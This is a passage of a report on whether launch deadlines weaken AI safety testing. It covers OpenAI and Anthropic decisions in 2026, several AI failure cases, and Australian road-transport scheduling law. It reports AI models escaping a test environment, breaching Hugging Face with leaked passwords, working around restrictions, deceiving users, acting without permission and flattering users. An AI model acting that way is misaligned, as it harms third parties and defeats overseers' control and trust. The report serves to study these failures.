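A board can stop a launch only if it hears about a problem in time. If testing takes a week and the launch follows a few days later, directors will probably see a summary written by the people who ran the tests, much as NASA's senior officials did before the Challenger launch.

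The people who give the advice at OpenAI changed during 2026. In February the company disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and made its head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The team explained the company's mission and did not approve launches, so this probably had little direct effect on release decisions. By August, Axios reported, Achiam had left, along with the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. These departures could weaken safety staff in arguments about launch dates, since new managers have less experience of earlier launches. But within six weeks of that report, Heidecke's successor, Saachi Jain, publicly explained why OpenAI would not release a finished model.

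### Who has to prove what

Test results are often ambiguous, so the launch decision depends heavily on whether safety staff have to show that a model is dangerous or the product team has to show that it is safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A thorough test would detect the ability 70% of the time if it were present, a rushed test would detect it only 30% of the time, and neither would raise a false alarm. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 11%. If the rushed test finds nothing, the chance is still 23%.

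A lab that launches unless somebody has found a danger will launch after either the thorough test or the rushed one. A lab that launches only when the remaining risk is below 15% will launch after the thorough test but wait after the rushed one. Cutting the tests short makes a launch easier under the first rule, because testers find fewer problems, but harder under the second.

OpenAI used something like the second rule in August 2026, when it restricted work on a model without first requiring proof that the model was dangerous. The top level for hacking ability in its framework is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. On August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra.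 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

When it monitors models during training, the company also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that alert the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

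OpenAI seems to have been less strict about Astra's behaviour than about its hacking ability. It launched Astra even though Apollo's short outside test had been inconclusive. The decision may well have been sound, because OpenAI had other evidence, including its simulation of past coding tasks and a test in which Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused it permission.

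### How written rules bend

A safety framework should make it harder to overrule bad results, because the company chose the thresholds before it knew which model would cross them. But the company writes the framework and can change it. In the version it published in April 2025, OpenAI stated that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

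OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If followed, these conditions rule out a quiet change the night before a launch, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

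The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them, because criminals can switch to the rival's model when OpenAI's refuses them. OpenAI would then lose customers by keeping its safeguards, with little benefit to the public.

This argument works much better for misuse than for accidents. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, it does not matter that another company's agent might have done the same. If each of two models has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, releasing the second raises the chance of at least one accident from 5% to almost 10%.

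Critics thought the clause would speed up the race between labs. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, saw a "race to the bottom". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated the framework but objected that it had quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models.

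OpenAI justified the Astra launch by pointing to its safeguards, not to this clause. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that it could release the model because its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn note that before the 2025 update, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The two standards aren't directly comparable, because the old one rated risk after safeguards and the new one rates capability before them. Still, the launch decision now depends much more on whether staff judge the safeguards to be good enough, and a deadline can influence that judgement more easily than a fixed score.

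A company can also decide that a test may no longer block a launch. OpenAI did this in the 2025 update with persuasion, the risk that people would use a model to manipulate others, for example in an election. It moved the problem to its terms of service and its monitoring of users. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies dropping risks just as their models approach them. Both could be right, since companies can more easily dismiss a risk that is hard to measure.

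Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its safeguards, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the company "dialed back that language". Anthropic now promises to "delay" development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promising to stop alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen and Vaughan found in older industries.

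The condition about leading the race is also weak because, if every lab adopted it, the promise would bind at most one lab at a time, and each could sincerely believe that another was ahead. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could have taken that claim as a reason its promise did not apply.

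Axios reported that Anthropic relied on the safeguards in a 186-page report when it said in August that it did not need to pause. Days later OpenAI, traditionally the less cautious of the two in public, announced that it had paused some of its work.

### David Robinson's account

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes his main complaint, that OpenAI fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

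Robinson objects to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards when they appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. This is a reasonable way to catch rare faults that do little damage, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but it works less well when the first failure does serious damage. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives Robinson's example of autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals' computer systems. He wants labs to copy nuclear plants and airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

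OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both in the weeks before the essay appeared. But a company can hold back one bad model and still rush the others, so the reply doesn't really answer a complaint about pace.

Robinson is a valuable witness because he saw 12 launches from the inside, while most of the testers who complained to journalists did so anonymously. The complaint Reuters reports is about OpenAI's habits as a whole and includes no example of a test that the company cut from a particular launch to meet a date. It is therefore better evidence of constant production pressure at OpenAI than of any specific failure. Robinson also thinks new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. That fits the Columbia investigation,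 where investigators needed interviews as well as charts to understand the pressure on staff.

### Astra slows down, August 2026

OpenAI held back work on its models for two reasons that summer. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The second reason was the August finding about Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

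Some training and testing of Astra continued during the pause because it already met the new security rules. A significant number of other jobs waited for engineers to move them to safer systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

OpenAI used some of the time to test Astra more thoroughly. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and also found two previously unknown flaws. The extra testing settled a question that had been open on August 7, with a worse result for OpenAI, which now had to treat Astra as Critical.

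OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after it was first announced. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A lab can ease the conflict between test results and a launch date by launching on time but restricting access to the riskiest abilities. This approach depends on the restrictions working, and it does little about a model that misbehaves during ordinary tasks.

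Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign. She thought pacing should mean giving labs enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed length of delay. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, rushing can drive staff away, which executives notice immediately, unlike most of the harm it causes. He added that market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment from the inside would determine how long such efforts last.

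### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest case of a lab dropping a launch date, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it a cancellation.

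Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). First, it did poorly on alignment tests, and Ray adds that it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. Second, it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The second problem came with a commercial strength. The model had become more persistent, and people expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

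This case is better evidence than the August pause because the company had a planned launch month and a finished model, and gave up the launch because of a test result. The result does not seem to have crossed any of the framework's danger thresholds. Jain spoke of alignment tests, and OpenAI had written in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos Preview when no rule required it. Executives can use their discretion to be more careful than their rules require, as well as less careful.

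Outsiders can't tell how bad the results were, because OpenAI described them without publishing the scores. Several researchers welcomed the decision to cancel the launch in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

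### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and planned to wait 14 days before using each one for research into more capable models.

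Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay. A likely reason the effect is so much shorter than the delay is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so it could make up much of the lost time once training began.

The forecast measures the effect on the race, not on Anthropic's own safety. The six weeks may still have given engineers time to make the model harder to steal, even if the world reached dangerous capabilities almost as soon as before. After the Astra slowdown, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge, and the small figure supports that argument.

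A delay before pretraining is also easier to arrange than one after it, because no customers are waiting for the model yet and no executive has announced a launch month. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its prospectus, so the announcement wasn't a complete surprise to investors.

### Comparison with launches that went ahead

Four things might explain why these launch dates moved when others didn't: a measured decline in safety, a named person who was responsible for the decision, attention from outside the company, and another model ready to sell.

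| Decision | Measured problem | Who answered for it | Outside attention beforehand | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024: launched on time | Nothing alarming in a week of tests | A company spokeswoman | Little | An earlier version, already tested |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025: launched, then withdrawn | None, though some testers felt uneasy | The company | Little | The existing GPT-4o |
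| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: slowed, then launched | Critical hacking ability; harder to monitor, but better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol | Sam Altman | Heavy | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: cancelled | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment and permission | Saachi Jain | Heavy | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026: training delayed | No model to test yet | Dario Amodei | Heavy | Existing Claude models |

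A measured decline probably helped safety staff win the argument over GPT-6.1. Before the GPT-4o update, testers had only a feeling that something was off, while those in favour of launching had user ratings. In September 2026, Jain could point to tests on which the new model did worse than the old one. But a decline doesn't always stop a launch. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, even though the model scored better on alignment. OpenAI released it anyway. The company evidently treated worse behaviour as a reason to stop and weaker monitoring as a problem it could manage, although weaker monitoring makes good behaviour harder to verify.

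There is less evidence for a named decision-maker. Jain, Altman and Amodei explained decisions in public, but the person who explains a decision may not have made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision, and Jain's interview doesn't establish which of them cancelled GPT-6.1. All three were also explaining cautious decisions, which executives have good reason to put their names to. It would be more informative to know who approved the GPT-4o update despite the testers' doubts.

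All three of the 2026 cases drew intense outside attention. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes security incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In the week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A few weeks later, releasing a model known for acting without permission would have been embarrassing, whatever the test results. The announcement also came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and Reece suspected OpenAI had timed it to lower expectations.

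Delaying a launch costs a lab much less when it has another model to sell. Suppose a lab's current model earns 100 a week and a new one would earn 110. A four-week delay costs the lab 40. If it had nothing else to sell, the same delay would cost 440, or 11 times as much. OpenAI was close to the first situation, having launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. But Reece thought that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was drawing customers away, so a delay could still have lost OpenAI revenue. Having another model to sell is not enough by itself to make a lab delay, since OpenAI had one before both GPT-4o launches and went ahead each time.

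Five decisions are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially as GPT-6.1 met nearly all of them. None of the five involves a lab giving up its only competitive product while few people were watching, which would be much stronger evidence that test results can outweigh a date. The public record also leaves out models that labs drop quietly. Fortune reports that OpenAI deactivated, and never publicly named, an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. If the attack had not become public, outsiders might never have learned that the model existed, let alone whether it had a launch date.

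## Tracing AI failures back to deadlines

Six AI failures between 2023 and 2026 left enough public evidence to apply the four-part test for whether a deadline was the cause. The test has these criteria: there was a set date, a safety step was cut because of it, the failure caused harm or serious risk, and the cut step would probably have caught the problem. The harm is easy to establish in most of these cases, but there is much less evidence that a deadline contributed to it.

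### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft showed its new Bing to the press on February 7, 2023, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. On February 15, Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke replies that didn't match the tone it had designed. Two days later, it limited each chat to five questions.

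The launch date is public, and competition with Google is a plausible reason for it, since Google had announced Bard the day before. There is also some evidence that a safety step was shortened. In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft against rushing it into Bing without more training, because reducing the wrong and bizarre answers would take time. The order of the releases fits this account. Bing was running on GPT-4, as Microsoft later confirmed, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name on March 14.

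More testing with long conversations would probably have caught the fault, because a journalist found it in a single evening. Microsoft may have had a warning in November 2022, when someone using an earlier trial version in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about the chatbot's rude replies.

Yet Microsoft could have fixed the problem without delaying the launch, by imposing on the first day the five-question limit it introduced ten days later. In its February 15 post, it described "social entertainment" as a use of the chatbot that it was still learning about. If its designers expected people to ask a few short questions, as they do with a search engine, an extra month of testing short questions would have found little. The deadline may explain why nobody fixed the behaviour in long chats, or Microsoft may not have expected people to have them.

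### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday they started restoring the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, as well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

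The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's review doesn't mention a deadline. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, or about one every ten weeks, so staff may have been working to a regular schedule. But nothing in the review suggests that anyone skipped a test to keep to it. OpenAI now describes its decision to trust the user ratings over the testers' unease as "the wrong call".

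Running the same user test for longer would have made the wrong decision easier to reach. Suppose 55% of 1,000 users prefer the new model, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the company waits until 100,000 people have tried it, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points. The company can then be almost certain that users prefer the new model, but it still hasn't measured whether the model flatters them.

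OpenAI might have released the update even if it had scored badly for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while it used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. After the failure, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

A short delay might have helped if OpenAI had used it to get detailed feedback from volunteers. The problem became obvious within a weekend of general use, so a few days of this testing could have exposed it. OpenAI said it would add such a phase before some future releases, but there is no evidence that a deadline had kept it from doing so earlier.

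### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The family's claims concern GPT-4o as it was before the flattering update, which came out two weeks after Adam's death.

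Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on May 14. According to the complaint, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Besides OpenAI, the family is suing up to ten unnamed investors, whom it accuses of pressing the company to release the model early.

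The lawyers make these claims largely "upon information and belief", which means they think the claims are true but have no first-hand knowledge. They cite press reports for the allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into one week. They also quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet "the shipping date". Saunders is a named insider, but in the quoted words he was describing a general pattern rather than tests of how GPT-4o talks about suicide.

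The week of testing doesn't fill this gap, because it covered catastrophic risks. The lawyers need to show that the same rush also cut the testing of conversations about mental health. OpenAI disputes this and told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

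GPT-4o could have passed those tests and still been unsafe in long conversations. From the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, the lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that on those it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns, the figure fell to 73.5%. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Microsoft had found a similar weakness in Bing two years earlier.

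If 26.5% of test conversations fail, a team that runs ten independent ones has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. OpenAI may have chosen unusually hard conversations, so ordinary ones might fail less often, but a team could run a few dozen in a day once it had written them. A week would have been long enough to find the weakness, which six months of single-question tests might have missed. The deadline matters here only if it explains why nobody wrote the longer tests, and the complaint cites no document showing that it does.

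The lawyers also blame "deliberate design choices" meant to keep users talking, an explanation that has little to do with the launch date. They allege that five days before the launch, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instead told it to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, nine months after the launch, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of forbidden content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. The family says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, after this change.

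If OpenAI wanted those rules, a later launch would probably not have changed them. The lawyers reply that haste led to contradictory rules, which required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant. More time might have exposed that conflict. But OpenAI had 11 months between the launch and Adam's death to correct it, so the launch date can explain only part of the failure.

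To blame the deadline for the death, the family needs four things to be true: the deadline led OpenAI to drop tests of long conversations, those tests would have exposed the weakness, OpenAI would then have fixed it, and the fix would have prevented the death. Even if each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is only 41%, assuming they are independent.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context, but doesn't discuss how long the company tested GPT-4o. Both sides' accounts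 of the chats could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer later.

The company also argues that Section 230 bars the claims. This US law has largely protected online platforms from lawsuits, mostly over what their users post. If a judge accepts that defence, the case could end without a ruling on the testing.

No court had settled the dispute by December 2026. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others in February, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. He also paused the cases and barred motions to force either side to hand over documents until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the team of lawyers leading the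 plaintiffs' side.

By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to stricter rules on defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

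The case could eventually produce the best evidence on deadlines, because the lawyers can ask for the original launch plan, the test schedule and any messages in which safety staff requested more time. But a verdict for the family would not by itself show that the deadline caused the death, because their first claim is strict product liability for a defective design, which doesn't require proof that the company rushed.

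### Grok, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, praised Hitler and made other antisemitic posts on the social network X. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the next day. Musk had announced in June that Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, but the timing alone doesn't show that a rushed launch caused the posts.

The evidence points to a cause other than a deadline. xAI apologised on July 12 and blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok, the X chatbot, with its instructions. The change was active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. It instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI said this led Grok to echo the views of extremist users.

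This account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of code because it was about to sell a new model. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card and published one only in August. That is a reason to doubt how carefully xAI launched Grok 4, but it doesn't show that the launch date led anyone to skip a check on the X chatbot.

A basic check would probably have caught the problem, because the chatbot misbehaved in public within hours. xAI also had a recent reason to check. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's instructions without review. In its July apology, xAI didn't explain who had reviewed the new change or whether the upcoming launch had rushed the review.

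Grok's instructions, OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings and the design choices in the Raine complaint all concern keeping users interested or pleased. Competition for users may well explain this, as it explains many launch dates. But while a company that rushes its tests can take longer over them, one that rewards its model for pleasing people has to change the reward. A longer schedule could simply give it more time to make the model pleasing.

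### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so a longer testing window before release would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI explains in its technical report that two models were trying to solve hacking exercises in a closed test environment. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, partly by using passwords that other people had leaked online. The more active model was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it had no launch date.

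OpenAI and two outside research organisations published separate reports on the Hugging Face attack on the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

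In this case, more testing could have increased the danger. If each day of testing in a leaky environment carries a 1% chance of an escape, the chance is about 7% over a week and 25% over four weeks. A longer testing window reduces the risk that customers get a dangerous model, but only if the lab can contain the model during testing.

Pressure on internal work could still have mattered, because OpenAI had several chances to stop:

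| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | OpenAI staff notice an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop them |
| July 5 | After a crash, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared software service, and shuts it down |
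| July 7 | The hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents start getting out to the internet through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |

The restart on July 7 looks hasty because it came two days after OpenAI discovered a serious break-in to its own software. A deadline would have given the research team a reason to resume quickly, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in its account of the restart. The leaders responsible for incident response may instead have thought they had fixed the problem, because they didn't yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

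A longer pause would have helped only if engineers had used it to look for flaws besides the one they knew about, because the agents got out through a different one. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. To test whether a deadline played a part, investigators would need the on-call staff's messages from June 27, the name of whoever approved the restart, and any date that person was trying to meet.

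OpenAI had also switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that running models inside labs without such safeguards was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he didn't name one. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Chan's complaint that labs do too little red-teaming of models they use internally. A lack of time could explain this, but a lab with no deadline might still switch off safeguards for a test because they would hide what the model can do.

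Axios reports that some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start while a model is still in training. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thought earlier tests, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but none would solve the underlying problem of containing a system much smarter than the people who built the container.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

Anthropic's recent incidents provide a comparison because no deadline is known to have contributed to them. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, which ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Axios reports that someone had accidentally given the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment.

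On October 9, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the case.

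Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so its launch date can't have shortened this test. An internal research deadline might have, but Anthropic didn't report one. The company responded to the failure by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the means of doing harm whether or not the people running the tests are rushed.

The comparison weakens the case for blaming a deadline for the Hugging Face breach. Both companies gave capable agents a route to real systems and were slow to notice what the agents were doing. If this can happen when nobody is known to be rushing, learning that OpenAI had a deadline would not be enough to show that the deadline caused the breach.

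### The evidence for each finding

In the table below, "documented" means the company has acknowledged the point or public records establish it. "Alleged" means somebody has claimed it without publishing proof. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle it, so a deadline may still have existed. The last column covers whether a missing safety step would have caught the problem, regardless of why it was missing. The table includes only six well-known failures, so it can't show how often deadlines cause failures in general.

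| Failure | Someone set a date | The date cut a safety step | Harm or serious risk | The missing step would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Alleged |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Documented, though the claim that Altman moved it to beat Google is alleged | Alleged for mental health tests | Death documented; ChatGPT's role alleged | Alleged |
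| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown for the change to the X chatbot | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Documented by OpenAI's own test of its usual safeguards |
| Anthropic's website incidents, reported October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Documented, mostly minor | Unknown |

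## Road transport law: duties on those who set the schedule, and the prosecutions

Australian transport prosecutors rarely have to prove that a deadline caused harm, because the law lets them charge a company over unsafe schedules before anyone crashes. They can also charge the executives, schedulers and customers who influenced a journey. But nearly all the companies and people they have prosecuted ran the lorries or managed the drivers, and hardly any were customers.

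### The duties

The Heavy Vehicle National Law (HVNL) covers vehicles over 4.5 tonnes in every Australian state and territory except Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Its primary duty, in section 26C, requires everyone in the chain of responsibility to ensure the safety of their own transport activities so far as is reasonably practicable. That means weighing how likely and how serious the harm is against the available precautions and their cost. A scheduler can't guarantee that drivers will stay awake, but can easily plan trips that leave time for rest. The duty also covers conduct that encourages a driver to speed or break the rest rules, so a customer can breach it without having any direct contact with the vehicle.

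Section 26D gives executives a personal duty of due diligence. They have to understand the risks, provide enough staff and money to manage them, and check that people follow the company's procedures. An executive who signs a good fatigue policy but never asks about it again has not met this duty.

Section 26E bans requests and contracts that would cause a driver to speed, drive while tired or break the rules on work and rest. It applies to anyone, including people outside the ten roles in the chain. Someone can break it without meaning to, because it covers what they "ought reasonably to know" as well as what they do know. The NHVR advises that a court can consider the person's experience, training and qualifications, so a logistics manager has less excuse than a farmer who sends one load a year.

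In one NHVR example, a customer urgently needs a large item moved from Brisbane to Sydney. He agrees a fee with a transport company's logistics manager, and they then agree that he will pay double if the item arrives within ten hours of leaving Brisbane. The trip is roughly 900 kilometres, so the driver would have to average 90 km/h, or about 95 km/h after taking the half-hour of rest that the standard rules require at a minimum. The speed limit for heavy vehicles is at most 100 km/h, so any roadworks or queue would force the driver to either miss the deadline or break the law.

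Mark and Sarah may both have committed an offence by making the second agreement, even if nobody threatens the driver and the lorry never leaves the depot. The offence is tying the doubled fee to an arrival time that a driver can't lawfully meet. The doubled fee isn't unlawful in itself, and the same bonus for arriving within 14 hours would be much harder to object to.

In another example, a new lorry vibrates above 70 km/h, and the manager of a repair workshop asks the driver to demonstrate this on a nearby street with a limit of 60 km/h, because he has no time to go further. He offers to rebook the lorry for another day if she refuses. The manager has still committed an offence by encouraging her to speed, even though he has no part in deliveries.

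The NHVR also warns against penalty clauses for late delivery, delivery windows that leave no room for delays, and per-kilometre pay rates that reward drivers for skipping breaks. It recommends allowing extra time for delays and giving drivers someone to call when they are late.

### Penalties

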